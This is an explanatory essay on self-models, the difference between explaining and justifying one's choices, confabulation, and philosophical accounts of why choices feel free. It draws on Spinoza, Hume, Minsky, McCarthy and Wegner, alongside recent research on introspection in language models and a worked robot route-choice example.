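# Self-Models, Explaining One's Own Choices, and the Feeling of Free Will

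## What are a self-model, a self-explanation and a feeling of free will?

A self-model is whatever inside an agent lets it answer questions about itself, such as how tall it is, whether it would take a bribe, or why it caught the earlier train. People have one, and some animals and computer programs may have one too. The counterpart of a self-model is a model of others, which an agent uses to predict and explain what other agents do based on their beliefs, goals and habits. Psychologists call this ability "theory of mind".

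Much of the interest in self-models comes from an old puzzle about choice. Someone who orders the soup rather than the salad usually feels that the choice was open and that she made it, and if a friend asks her why, she has an answer ready. Both the feeling and the answer can be mistaken. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1965), in *Matter, Mind and Models*, proposed that the idea of free will arises where a person's self-model has no account of how a choice came about. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied these questions, and researchers who study language models (the programs behind chatbots) have lately joined them. People in these fields use words such as "reason", "introspection" and "free" in different senses, so the terms need some care.

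### Models of the world and models of oneself

Minsky defined A* as a model of A for an observer B to the extent that B can use A* to answer B's own questions about A. The definition includes the observer because different observers have different questions. A street map is a model of a city for a walker looking for the station, but hardly one for a tenant who wants to know which streets are noisy at night. B will think A* a good model if, on the questions B cares about, the answers B gets from it mostly agree with those B would get from A. When A is the world, getting answers from A means running experiments, so a creature shows that it has a model when it can predict the result of an experiment without performing it.

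Minsky then applied this to a man, M, who lives in a world, W, and carries models of both inside him. An everyday question goes with each level:

- W* is his model of the world. "Will this glass break if I drop it?"
- M* is his model of himself. "How tall am I?"
- M** is his model of M*, that is, of his own self-model. "What kind of thing am I?"

The last question differs from the other two. The man can say how tall he is by consulting M*, but to say what kind of thing he is, he has to describe M* in general terms, so his answer will reflect the structure of M*. Minsky's own example was the belief that people consist of a mind and a body. He thought a person's self-model has two loosely joined parts, one for the body as a physical object and one for goals, meanings and social life. When the man says he has a mind as well as a body, he is reporting that division. He would therefore use M*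 to answer "Would I take the bribe?" but M** to answer "How do I make up my mind?"

Minsky did not expect anyone to find a region of the brain, or of a program, that held only W*, because some knowledge is used in understanding the question itself. He also admitted that he could not say exactly how the levels fit together, since in one sense the higher model must contain the lower and in another the lower can contain the higher. But he firmly held that a capable problem-solver needs some model of its own activity, because it has to plan, and to plan it must represent its own goals and resources.

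### Predicting, explaining and justifying a choice

A self-explanation is an agent's own account of why it made a choice. It is easily confused with two related ideas, and a hiring example from The Brains Blog's *Confabulation* helps to separate them. A member of a selection panel recommends Tim over Arya. When asked why, they say that Tim is more confident and has more relevant experience, but Arya matches him on both. The panel member is unaware that the preference came from negative associations with Arya's ethnicity and appearance.

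A colleague who had watched this person on ten earlier panels might have predicted the recommendation without knowing what caused it, because prediction requires only a regular pattern. Explaining the recommendation means naming what produced it, in this case the associations. Justifying it means giving considerations that count in its favour, such as confidence and experience, which are usually good ones whether or not they influenced anyone. The panel member was asked for an explanation but gave a justification (a poor one, given Arya's record), believing it was the explanation.

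People easily confuse explaining a choice with justifying it, because "why did you do that?" can be a request for causes, a defence, or both. Often this does no harm. If Tim really had been the more experienced candidate, and the panel member had chosen him for that reason, a single sentence would have both explained and justified the choice.

### Accurate, grounded and confabulated explanations

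A self-explanation can name the right cause by luck or hearsay. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, therefore ask for two properties in a language model's reports about itself. A report should be accurate, or "faithful" in their terms, meaning that it matches how the model behaves. It should also be grounded, meaning that it arises from the process it describes. They could measure accuracy by inferring from a model's choices how much weight it gives to the noise or price of a washing machine, asking it to state those weights, and comparing the two sets. This comparison can't establish grounding, because the weights could match for other reasons. To test grounding, a researcher has to intervene on the process and see what happens to the report.

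Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives an example of a self-description that is accurate but not grounded. A language model may describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" (a transformer is the standard design for such programs) because its training included the phrase, not because it inspected its own architecture. For Lindsey, a description is grounded if it would have changed had the inner state been different.

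The same thing happens to people. The November 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives the example of Kate, who wrongly believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her mother. If the therapist were right, and Kate explained a missed birthday visit by this distrust, her explanation would be accurate. But it would not be grounded, because she would be giving it on his authority and would have given it just as readily if a bad cold had kept her at home.

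Confabulation is a different failure: a sincere self-explanation that names causes which did not produce the choice. The panel member confabulates. Sincerity separates this from lying, and the mistake can be quite narrow, since the panel member does prefer Tim and is wrong only about where the preference came from. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, makes this point about everyday confabulation in general. People who confabulate need not be wrong about which attitudes they hold; what they offer is an ill-grounded explanation of them, usually because they lack the information that a better one would require. Her usage is somewhat wider than the definition just given, as an ill-grounded explanation can turn out true by accident. (Psychologists have produced confabulation in healthy people under laboratory conditions, so it is no mere symptom of brain injury.)

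All this draws on the idea that people have privileged access to their own minds, a way of knowing about themselves that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which other people can only infer from your face, your words or some physiological measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have described this privilege either as especially secure self-knowledge or as a method of knowing that only the person concerned can use. Both claims allow that people can be wrong about themselves, as Kate plainly is in the original story. A minority reject the privilege altogether. Gilbert Ryle suggested in 1949 that knowing oneself differs from knowing others at most in degree, and that any difference arises because each of us is always around to watch our own behaviour.

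Ryle's suspicion has a modern counterpart. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes to count a model's self-report as introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the state it describes. One test case was temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model can write a sentence and infer from its style whether the temperature was high or low. The temperature affects the report through the sentence, so there is a causal link. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) replies that such a link does not amount to privileged access. This seems correct, because a second model given the same prompt and sentence can also infer the temperature, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that the first model's reflection on itself makes it no more accurate. Similarly, a woman who concludes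 that she must be angry because she has just slammed a door is relying on evidence available to anyone else in the house. Lindsey rules out such cases by also requiring that the state influence the report inside the model, not through the model's earlier output.

### Three strands of felt freedom

Felt freedom is the sense, while choosing or afterwards, that a choice was open and up to oneself. The philosopher Timothy O'Connor describes this feeling in a decision to take a walk on a cool autumn evening. He is aware of motives for going and for staying, and several courses of action are real possibilities for him. It seems to him that he brings the decision about himself, "in a way not prefigured by what has gone before". *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?*, a 2025 survey by Honma, Inarimori and Kengo Miyazono, quotes the passage at length. The passage combines three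 thoughts that a person could have separately: that I caused this, that I could have done otherwise, and that nothing settled it beforehand.

Psychologists study the first of these as the sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who causes an action. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on the subject distinguishes this feeling from the facts about who did what and from a person's considered judgment about those facts. The feeling can be wrong. Patients with anarchic hand syndrome, which follows damage to the middle of the frontal lobes, make movements towards nearby objects and experience them as involuntary. More rarely, some patients with psychosis feel that they control events they have no influence on. The feeling also carries no information about alternatives, since a man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint can still feel that he is the one handing it over.

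"I could have done otherwise" has at least three readings. It may mean that I would have acted differently if I had chosen to. It may mean that I could have acted differently with everything up to that moment exactly as it was, which philosophers call the all-in sense. Or it may mean only that, while I was deliberating, nothing I knew or believed ruled out either option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) illustrates the difference between the first two with Luke, an agoraphobic who cannot even choose to go outside. He would go if he chose to, so the first reading is true of him, but in the all-in sense he could not have gone. Many philosophers conclude that the first reading is too weak to capture freedom, while others object that the all-in reading is too demanding.

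The third strand involves determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including choices. Someone who feels that nothing settled a choice beforehand feels that determinism was false of that choice. It is uncertain how many people feel this. Terence Horgan, whose argument Honma and Inarimori report, points out that not experiencing an action as determined is different from experiencing it as undetermined. A person who doesn't notice a cause may loosely describe this as noticing that there wasn't one.

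Experiments have not settled what ordinary people mean by "I could have chosen otherwise". In a pilot study by Nahmias and colleagues, which Honma and Inarimori review, 96 undergraduates with no training in the philosophy of free will imagined having that thought after a hard decision. About two thirds said they would mean that they could have chosen otherwise only if something, such as their desires, had been different. About a third said they would mean that they could have done so even if everything had been the same. Deery and colleagues found a different result in 2013. Their participants chose between two charities, some in imagination and some with real money at stake, and then learned what determinism is. Those who had felt able to choose either option, and who passed a short quiz, tended to agree that under determinism they could not really have chosen differently, with averages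 of 5.60 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale.

The later study at least explained determinism to people before asking about it, but this meant they had just been thinking about determinism when they recalled their feeling, which may have affected the memory. The quiz may also have been too easy. When Nadelhoffer and colleagues tested people who had passed a similar check, about 95 per cent still agreed with at least one statement that confused determinism with fatalism, and about as many agreed with at least one implying that beliefs and desires have no effect on action. The sense that nothing settled the choice may therefore be partly a product of the question, and the evidence that everyone experiences it is weaker than for the other two strands.

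### Positions on free will

Free will is different from the feeling of having it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on free will, philosophers typically understand it as the control that agents need over their actions and decisions in order to deserve blame or praise for them. Philosophers dispute what would follow if determinism were true, but whether it is true is a question for physics.

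Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. The Stoic Chrysippus held an early version, in which an action is up to you when it results from your own choice and not from outside compulsion, even though that choice has causes. Libertarianism about free will, which is unrelated to the political doctrine, is the view that free will exists and requires determinism to be false. Scepticism about free will, which a minority of philosophers hold, is the view that nobody has it. According to PhilPapers' *Free will skepticism*, sceptics usually argue that determinism is true and rules free will out, though some add that a choice left to chance would be no freer.

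All of these positions are consistent with people feeling free, and even a convinced sceptic can expect to feel free when next choosing from a menu. Galen Strawson (2011), in *Free will*, traces the whole problem to this feeling. He writes that in many people the experience of choosing produces a conviction of absolute responsibility, which philosophical arguments do not affect.

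## Why might lacking a model of one's own choosing feel like free will?

Writers before Minsky also traced the feeling of free will to a gap in what people know about how they choose. This view can be called the missing-model account. A woman who orders soup may know that she was cold, that the soup was cheap and that she likes leeks, but none of this seems to have made her choice inevitable, so it feels open. The gap alone can't explain the feeling, because people also lack a model of their own livers and don't feel free about what their livers do. The account must explain why a person who sees no cause feels that there was none, and why she then feels that she made the choice herself. Writers who have held the account differ mostly in how they explain these steps.

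### Spinoza on unknown causes

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza gave the account its classic form in his *Ethics* (1677). He writes that people believe themselves free "simply because they are conscious of their actions, and unconscious of the causes" (reprinted in Lander University's *The Reading Selection from The Ethics*). An onlooker can see the cause at once in each of his examples: an infant believes it wants milk of its own free will, an angry child believes it freely desires to run away, and a drunk believes he freely says things he will later wish he had kept to himself.

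Melamed (2017), in *The Causes of Our Belief in Free Will*, finds three conditions in Spinoza's explanation of why we believe we are free. The agent must have desires, be conscious of them, and be ignorant of their causes. A creature without desires would have nothing to call free, and one that never noticed its desires would form no beliefs about them. A person who could see every cause of her decisions would experience them much as she experiences going up in a lift. Spinoza thinks the three conditions together are enough to produce the belief.

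A choice can feel free even when the person knows some of its causes. In Melamed's example, he raises his right hand to illustrate a point. He knows why he moved a hand, but raising the left one or lowering the right would have illustrated the point just as well. The causes he knows about narrow the options without determining which one he takes, and he experiences what they leave unexplained as freedom.

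In a letter of 1674, which Melamed quotes, Spinoza imagines a moving stone that is aware only of its own striving to keep moving. The stone would believe that it kept moving only because it wanted to. Besides not knowing the other causes, it attributes its motion entirely to the one possible cause it is aware of, its own wish. Spinoza thought people do the same when they say that their actions depend on "the will". They don't know what the will is or how it moves the body, so the word only hides their ignorance. Melamed calls it a black box that explains nothing.

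### Hume's spectator

Some seventy years later, in *Of Liberty and Necessity*, Hume described how the same choice can seem open to the person making it but predictable to someone watching. While acting, he wrote, we often feel "a certain looseness", as though nothing in our situation led us to one action over another. A spectator seldom feels this about us. He can usually infer what we will do from our motives and character, and where he can't, he assumes he could if he knew every detail of our circumstances and temperament.

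Hume also described how people come to trust the feeling. When someone denies that we are free, we try choosing differently, find it easy, and conclude that we could have chosen differently before. We overlook our new motive, the wish to prove that we are free. Suppose a friend tells a man that he always orders the soup, so the man orders the salad and takes this as proof of his freedom. A friend who knows how contrary he is could have predicted the salad, because the friend's model of him includes the contrariness that he leaves out of his own explanation.

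This doesn't show that spectators generally know better. Hume conceded that sometimes neither the person nor anyone else can explain an action, and the man with the toothache in his example presumably knows before his guests do why he gave a peevish answer. The argument requires only that agents sometimes miss a cause of their choices that another person could find.

Hume had a further explanation. People believe they perceive a necessary connection between cause and effect when they watch physical objects, but they feel no such connection between motive and action when they look into their own minds, so they conclude that minds work differently. Hume thought they were wrong about the objects. People observe only that one kind of event regularly follows another, and they come to expect the second when they see the first. Motives and actions show the same regularity. On Hume's view, the gap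 in self-knowledge is less special than on Spinoza's, because people don't perceive a necessary connection between physical events either.

### Minsky's empty third part

Minsky writes that someone who thoroughly understands a machine or a program feels no urge to attribute volition to it, while someone who understands it less well must rely on an incomplete model. A programmer who knows why her chess program gave up a knight doesn't need to say that it wanted to, though the program's opponent may well say so. Our everyday models of human thought are very incomplete, and Minsky counts free will among the notions we use to fill the gaps.

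Suppose a man asks himself how his mind works, which in Minsky's scheme means consulting his model of his self-model. In some areas he recognises rules. He believes that he is short-tempered when he misses lunch and that he buys whatever his brother recommends. Minsky notes that such rules may be wrong. In other areas he finds no rules. He can't say, for instance, why he proposed marriage in March when he had meant to wait until the summer.

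Putting this down to chance would expose the man's self to what Minsky calls "the same indignity of remote control". If an inner coin toss decided the date of the proposal, he was no more in charge of it than if a law of psychology had forced it on him. He wants neither explanation, so he posits a third part of himself, a will, spirit or conscious agent, and says that this part decided.

But he can say nothing more about it. Suppose he later notices that he tends to make large decisions just after visiting his parents, and that he had visited them that March. He now has a rule, so he moves the proposal, or some of it, into the part of his self-model that contains rules. The same will happen with any other pattern he finds, so the third part never acquires any contents. Minsky concludes that people posit a will because they have fixed ideas about what a self-model must contain, not because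 they have information about themselves that needs a place.

Hume held that liberty, when it means the absence of necessity, is chance. Minsky agrees that people cannot explain how free will differs from random caprice, but he goes further and offers a reason why they insist that it does.

Minsky's claim that every regularity we notice is moved out of the will and into the rules is harder to accept. Hume writes of an honest and wealthy friend whom he trusts not to stab him for a silver inkstand. He is as sure of this as he is that his solidly built house will not fall down. The friend presumably knows it about himself too, but he would hardly say that a rule, rather than his own will, keeps him from murder. People seem to treat many of their steadiest dispositions as their own will, and to exclude only influences that look foreign to them, such as hunger or a visit to their parents. Minsky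 could reply that the friend is using "will" loosely to mean his character, which belongs among the rules. But then the third part is empty because of how Minsky sorts the entries, not because of anything he has discovered about people.

Minsky also conjectured why people reject both laws and chance as explanations of their choices. Children learn to recognise aggression and compulsion, and to dislike them whether they submit or resist. When they are older and are told that laws control their behaviour, they wrongly class this as another kind of compulsion. Resisting a law of nature is futile, but the resentment remains, and people rationalise it with defective explanations because the alternative is emotionally unacceptable to them.

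Minsky gave no evidence for this explanation, and it accounts for a dislike of laws better than a dislike of chance, because bullies do not usually act at random. Hume's work contains a simpler reason for disliking chance. He argued that a person earns neither honour nor infamy from an action that comes from nothing lasting in his character. A man who wants credit for his proposal therefore has a motive to deny that it came from chance, whatever happened in his childhood. Minsky's main argument works with either explanation, because it requires only that people dislike chance.

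### From seeing no cause to believing there is none

Minsky describes what people put in the gap, but he says less about why they believe that the cause itself is missing, when it might only be their knowledge of it that is missing. The philosopher Shaun Nichols addressed this in his book *Bound* (2015). Kissel (2022), in *Thinking Reasonably about Indeterministic Choice Beliefs*, explains the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

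1. I detect no cause that settles my choice.
2. If there were such a cause, I would detect it.
3. So there is no such cause.

Premise 1 requires only that people do not experience the choice as determined, which is the weaker of the two claims Horgan distinguishes. According to Kissel, those who favour this explanation doubt that anyone can say what it would be like to experience a choice as undetermined.

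Premise 2 therefore has to treat a failure to find something as evidence that it isn't there, which is sometimes reasonable. A man who sees no piano in his sitting room can conclude that there isn't one, but he can't conclude the same about fleas, because he wouldn't expect to see them. Premise 2 treats the causes of a choice like the piano, as things we would notice if they were there. Kissel describes the premise as an implicit background belief, so nobody needs to recite the argument while choosing from a menu.

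Nichols thought that this inference conflicts with another habit of mind. His reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that he credits people with an "explanatory compulsion", a tendency to assume that every event, human actions included, has a cause. In their own case they look for the cause of an action, fail to find one that settles it, and take the failure as evidence. They end up with two convictions that do not fit together, and Nichols traces the philosophical problem of free will to this conflict. He also thought premise 2 false, because introspection is a poor guide to what influences our decisions. (Whether that discredits the belief in free will is a further matter.)

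### Why digestion does not feel free

Not knowing what causes a process isn't enough to make it feel free. A man has no idea how his stomach is breaking down his lunch, but he doesn't feel that he is digesting it freely.

Spinoza's other conditions answer part of this objection. The man has no conscious desire to digest, so there is nothing for him to feel free about. But suppose he suddenly craves pickled herring. He is conscious of this desire and can't tell where it came from, yet he would be more likely to say that the craving came over him than that he freely chose it.

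Melamed considers a similar difficulty about tables. Spinoza believed that everything strives to persist, including tables, so his explanation seems to imply that we should credit tables with free will. Yet if a table moved across the room, we would look for a magnet or a transparent wire. Melamed replies on Spinoza's behalf that we ascribe desires only to things we think are like us. That may be right about tables, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty about the craving, because the man already knows that the craving is his own desire.

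Premise 2 covers both cases. The man does not expect to observe how his stomach works, so he concludes nothing when he detects no cause there. He also has fairly low expectations of seeing what causes his cravings. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Kozuch and Nichols, 2011) reports surveys in which people expected to see what leads to their decisions more than what leads to their urges. So when a person sees no cause for a craving, he will assume there is a hidden one, but he is readier to think that nothing settled a decision.

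To explain why people are so confident about decisions, Kozuch and Nichols draw on work by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who asked people to rate how well they understood zips, flush toilets and other devices. People rated their understanding highly at first, but lowered their ratings after trying to explain a device in detail. Their ratings did not fall in this way after they described how to bake cookies or recounted the plot of a film. Rozenblit and Keil called the overconfidence an illusion of explanatory depth. They suggested that seeing a device's distinct parts can make people think they understand how it works.

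Kozuch and Nichols think that people are prone to the same mistake about their decisions. When they introspect, they find distinct parts, such as the thought of the soup, the thought of its price and the intention to order it. Mentioning these usually seems to explain the decision. They have no way to tell when the explanation is complete, and hardly anything proves it wrong.

Kissel thinks the explanation still proves too much. Suppose you see a ball land in a potted plant, and the lights immediately go out. You don't see anything necessitate the darkness, but you assume that something hidden did. Kissel asks why people wouldn't assume the same about their choices, unless they already believed that choices are different. One reply, based on Premise 2, is that people know they can't see the wiring but think they can see what goes into a decision.

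Kissel has two answers to this. The first is that the illusion of explanatory depth is too similar in decisions and in other domains to explain the difference. The second is that people also have the illusion about locks and bicycles, which they regard as deterministic mechanisms. If they have the same illusion about their choices, they must think of their choices as deterministic mechanisms too, so the illusion does not easily explain why they believe the opposite. Kissel (2018), in *Indeterministic intuitions and the Spinozan strategy*, had already rejected both explanations Nichols offers in *Bound*.

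The point about locks seems too strong. A person can overestimate how much of something she sees without believing that it is deterministic, and her conclusion depends on what she seems to see. The parts of a lock appear to allow only one outcome. Reasons appear to incline a person towards an action without necessitating it, as Terence Horgan puts it in a passage that Kozuch and Nichols quote. Someone who overestimates how much she sees of both will conclude that the lock had to open but that she did not have to order the soup. Kissel's other point is harder to answer, because Kozuch and Nichols compared decisions with urges and associations but not with locks, so they did not measure whether people are more overconfident about decisions than about devices.

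Even if the inference works as Nichols says, it leads people only to believe that nothing settled their choice. Someone who watches a coin land might believe the same about the coin, but she would call the result chance rather than free. To conclude that they have free will, people must also deny that their own choices happen by chance, and Minsky supplies this step.

### A robot that leaves out its own habit

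For example, a delivery robot might score each route by weighting speed and safety equally, then add 1 point to the route it took last time. Its self-model includes the two weights but not the added point. Route A is slightly faster, route B is safer, and the robot took A last time.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 7 | 6 |
| Safety | 6 | 8 |
| Score the robot in fact uses (0.5 speed + 0.5 safety, plus 1 for the last route) | 7.5 | 7.0 |
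| Score according to its self-model (0.5 speed + 0.5 safety) | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Score with invented weights (0.7 speed + 0.3 safety) | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The robot uses its self-model to predict that it will take B, but it takes A. If someone asks it why, it might report that a random factor decided the choice. This is false, because each trip along A earns A the extra point for the next day, as anyone who watched for a week would see.

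Or the robot might simply report "I chose A". This is true but explains nothing. It has the same role as Minsky's will, because the robot uses it for a result that it has no rule for and does not attribute to chance.

Finally, the robot might invent a reason, its version of a confabulation, and report that it cares more about speed than safety, in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3. This explanation fits the choice, since A wins by 6.7 to 6.6 with those weights. If *w* is the weight on speed and 1 − *w* the weight on safety, A scores 6 + *w* and B scores 8 − 2*w*, so any *w* greater than two thirds would fit too. We can't distinguish any of these explanations from the truth by looking at a single choice, but we can by changing the robot's history. If it had taken B yesterday, its real scores would be 6.5 for A and 8.0 for B, and it would take B, whereas the invented weights would still favour A.

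The robot's report will depend partly on whether its self-model marks the list of factors as complete. If it does, the robot can reason, as Nichols describes, that no factor on the list favoured A overall and there are no other factors, so nothing settled the choice. If the self-model allows for unlisted factors, the robot can give a fourth report, that something it has no record of settled the choice. This is what the man says about his craving for herring. An engineer could switch the robot from one report to the other by changing that one entry in the self-model, without changing how the robot picks routes.

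The engineer is also in the position of Hume's spectator. She has seen in the log that the robot always repeats its last route, so she predicts A. If the robot reads the log too and adds the habit to its self-model, it will calculate 7.5 against 7.0 and predict A as well. It can then explain the choice with a rule instead of saying only "I chose."

The example has two weaknesses as a picture of felt freedom. Nothing in it requires the robot to feel anything, and the robot expected to do one thing but did another. A person who resolves to order salad and then finds himself asking for chips may well feel less free than usual. Spinoza noticed this in the Lander University passage, where he says that people would believe themselves free in everything if they had not done things they later regretted, or seen the better course and followed the worse.

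Changing the safety of route B to 7 makes the example more like ordering the soup, or raising the right hand rather than the left. In the self-model, the two routes now tie at 6.5, while the habit still gives A a real score of 7.5. With no prediction to contradict, the robot takes A without hesitation, and as far as it can tell, it could just as easily have taken B. The missing-model account is therefore more plausible when the self-model leaves the outcome open than when it gets the outcome wrong.

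### What a gap leaves unexplained

Nichols's argument ends in a belief, but people can still feel free after their beliefs change, as sceptics do. Moauro (2023) points out in *Spinoza on Freedom, Feeling Free, and Acting for the Good* that Spinoza may well have felt free while denying that he was. Melamed compares the feeling to the way the sun still looks close to someone who has learned how far away it is. Either the inference runs automatically, whatever a person believes about premise 2, or something else also produces the feeling.

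The conclusion that nothing settled my choice also matches only one part of the feeling of freedom. Kissel points out that it does not explain why a choice seems to be up to me, or why it seems that I could have done otherwise. Minsky and Spinoza help explain the first. Minsky's man rejects both rules and chance as the cause of his choice, so he names himself as the cause. Spinoza's imagined stone thinks it moves because it wishes to, since that wish is all it is aware of.

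Barry (2016), in *Spinoza and the Feeling of Freedom*, argues that ignorance of causes cannot by itself produce the sense that one could have done otherwise. He thinks that, for Spinoza, the mind must also waver between incompatible actions. Moauro illustrates this with breakfast. Some mornings he has cereal at home, and on others he has a cornetto and a cappuccino at a bar. He associates morning with both, but he can't picture himself doing both at once, so his mind goes back and forth between them. He then mistakes this wavering for a power to do either.

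Hume similarly wrote that the will produces an image of itself even on the side it did not choose, and that we persuade ourselves this faint motion could have become the action. If Barry and Hume are right, a person feels she could have had the cereal partly because she pictured herself having it, and that picture is part of her self-model.

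## Could the feeling come from what the self-model contains instead?

Several writers go further than Barry and Hume and explain felt freedom entirely by what the self-model contains. Some point to a list of available actions, and others to a belief about what causes one's movements. None of these explanations covers all three strands of felt freedom equally well (that I caused this, that I could have done otherwise, and that nothing settled it beforehand), but they make predictions that the missing-model account does not.

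### "I can, but I won't"

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that useful robots would need a simple kind of free will. His motto for it was "I can, but I won't", which McCarthy (2000) credits to Sarah McCarthy, aged four. A child who says this has thought of an action, judged it possible and rejected it. McCarthy wanted a definition of "can" that would apply even to a deterministic machine.

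He treats the world as a set of connected machines. Each one changes state according to its present state and the signals it receives. To find out what one machine can do, he imagines cutting the wires that carry its output and feeding signals into the cut ends from outside. The machine can bring about a result if some sequence of signals on those wires would bring it about, even if the machine would never send that sequence.

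In McCarthy's example, machines A and C send signals to machine B, which keeps a running total. At each step B adds A's signal and twice C's signal. All three start in state 0, where A sends 2 and C sends 0. The total therefore goes from 0 to 2 and never decreases, so it will never be 1. But if A's wire had carried a 1 at that step, the total would have been 1. So A can make the total 1, but won't. C can't, because A's signal takes the total past 1 whatever C sends.

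What a man can do depends on where we make the cut. If we cut at his joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would carry him over it. If we cut where the nerves reach his muscles, he can't jump over the building, but he can ride a unicycle without having learned. If we cut further in, at an imagined "organ of will" that passes decisions to the rest of the brain, he can't dial the president's private number, because he doesn't know it. McCarthy thought all these notions of "can" were useful, and that moving the cut further in would eventually lead to one that covers only what the man actually does.

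If determinism is true, that last notion is the all-in sense of "could have done otherwise". McCarthy's more useful notions are closer to the weaker reading, "if I had chosen to". Like that reading, they wrongly imply that Luke, the agoraphobic, can go outside.

McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, applied this to the feeling of free will. A deterministic chooser can work in two stages, first listing its possible actions with their results and then picking the result it prefers. For example, Greedy John can take an action that leaves him with two million dollars or one that leaves him with one million. He prefers more money, so he will take the first. His preference settles the choice, but the list of options doesn't include which one he will take. McCarthy thought the sensation of free will arises because people can introspect on the stage at which they have identified their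 options.

Such a list is useful for more than the immediate choice. A typical chess program scores each legal move and plays the best one, without considering the moves as a set. A human player also notices when a position is "cramped" (few moves avoid disaster) and will try to cramp an opponent just to limit their safe moves. McCarthy thought a robot could likewise notice that it had too few options and arrange to have more next time. People do this when they drive to work instead of cycling so that they can shop on the way home if they want to.

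McCarthy's account mainly explains the sense that I could have done otherwise. It also easily explains why digestion doesn't feel free, since we have no list of ways to digest our food. And it predicts that practice will reduce felt freedom, because practice often replaces comparing options with an immediate response. An experienced driver who brakes by habit should feel less free than a learner who wonders whether to brake. The experienced driver may know no more about what moves his foot, so ignorance of causes alone gives no reason to expect this difference.

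Behaviour is weak evidence of whether an agent compares options. A noughts-and-crosses program that looks up every move in a table can play exactly like one that works out the consequences. McCarthy therefore designed a test for apes, which he left others to run, that would be hard to pass by memorising. An ape pushes a prize left or right, and the prize then bounces off six baffles towards the ape or a rival. The baffles can be set in 64 ways. If an ape practises on 32 of them and then gets the other 32 right without trial and error, it is probably working out where the prize will go.

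### Options that a planner marks as reachable

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) reaches a similar view by asking what "could" refers to. It begins with a simple planning program that has a starting point, a goal and a set of actions, and records the states it has found a way to reach. Someone who knows how to drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, can mark Berkeley as reachable without getting into the car. The program has to count its basic actions as reachable from the start, because otherwise it would have nothing to search. Yudkowsky proposes that human brains plan in a similar way, and that people experience the mark "reachable" as "I could".

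Yudkowsky uses this to explain why determinism seems to threaten freedom. A planner also needs a mark for the states it has ruled out. When people hear that the world is deterministic, they think they should put this mark on every action but one, which contradicts their sense that several are still available. He thinks they are mistaking a mark in a plan for a fact about physics. A man on a cliff could jump off, in the sense that jumping is one of his options. It may still be physically impossible that he will, because his brain will never choose to.

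McCarthy's cut wires let us define "reachable" by what would follow from an agent's outputs, so the word doesn't just repeat the "can" it was meant to explain. But marking an option as reachable isn't enough for felt freedom. A man planning his sister's holiday may mark Lisbon and Porto as reachable for her, and not know which she will pick, without feeling free about her choice. For a planner to feel free, its self-model must also represent the actions as its own.

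In *The Ultimate Source* (2008), Yudkowsky attributes the feeling to a combination of having options marked as reachable and not yet knowing which one you will take. An agent that decides by comparing options can't know the result before it has finished comparing them. McCarthy likewise notes that a reasoning program has not computed in advance what it will do. This ignorance of what one will choose ends when the agent decides, unlike the ignorance Spinoza described, which is about what caused the decision and may never end.

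Yudkowsky expects the feeling to disappear in a jail cell, or when a decision is so forced that the person never feels uncertain about it. A variant of John Locke's example distinguishes Yudkowsky's view from the missing-model account. Suppose a woman is reading in a room and someone quietly locks the door. She will feel free to leave as long as she thinks it is unlocked. If she hears the key turn, she will lose that feeling, although she has learned nothing about why she was sitting there.

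Yudkowsky also explains why people think something beyond their motives makes their choices. Someone who runs into a burning orphanage may reflect that her empathy didn't force her to, because she would have ignored it if she had needed to run next door to prevent a nuclear war. She can say something similar about each of her other motives, so she concludes that an extra self decided which to follow. He compares this to arguing that if no single neuron controls a choice, all the neurons together don't either. Her extra self resembles Minsky's empty "will", but she infers it by examining her motives one at a time, without having to dislike laws or chance.

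### Inferring that a thought caused an action

The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people feel they willed an action when they interpret their own thought as its cause. They do this when the thought comes just before the action and fits it, and they see no other likely cause. He asked readers to imagine a tree branch that always moved just after they thought about it moving. They would soon feel that they were moving it, but the feeling would vanish if the branch moved before the thought, if something else moved instead, or if they saw a squirrel on the branch.

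In 1999 Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested the theory on 51 students. Each student shared a computer mouse with a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters. Together they moved a cursor slowly over a picture of about fifty small objects, stopping every half-minute or so. After each stop the student rated from 0 to 100 how much they had intended it. The student also heard words over headphones, including the names of some objects in the picture. On four trials the partner forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The student heard the object's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

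The students gave these forced stops an average rating of 52. Their ratings were higher when the name came one or five seconds before the stop than when it came thirty seconds before or one second after. Merely having a relevant thought just before the stop seems to have made them more inclined to say they had intended something their partner did.

The experiment gives weaker support to the theory than people sometimes suppose. An average of 52 is close to the middle of the scale, which is a reasonable rating for a stop that two people seem to have made together. Sharing a mouse also removes much of the evidence people normally have about who is moving what, so the students may have relied on timing because they had little other evidence. And they rated their intention to stop, which isn't quite the same as feeling that they had caused the stop.

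Wegner went much further, concluding that conscious thoughts only preview actions, as a car's indicator previews a turn, while unconscious processes produce both the thought and the action. This doesn't follow from the claim that people infer their authorship. A doctor who infers a fracture from a swollen wrist may be right. The students' mistakes show that inferences about authorship can be wrong, but not that they usually are.

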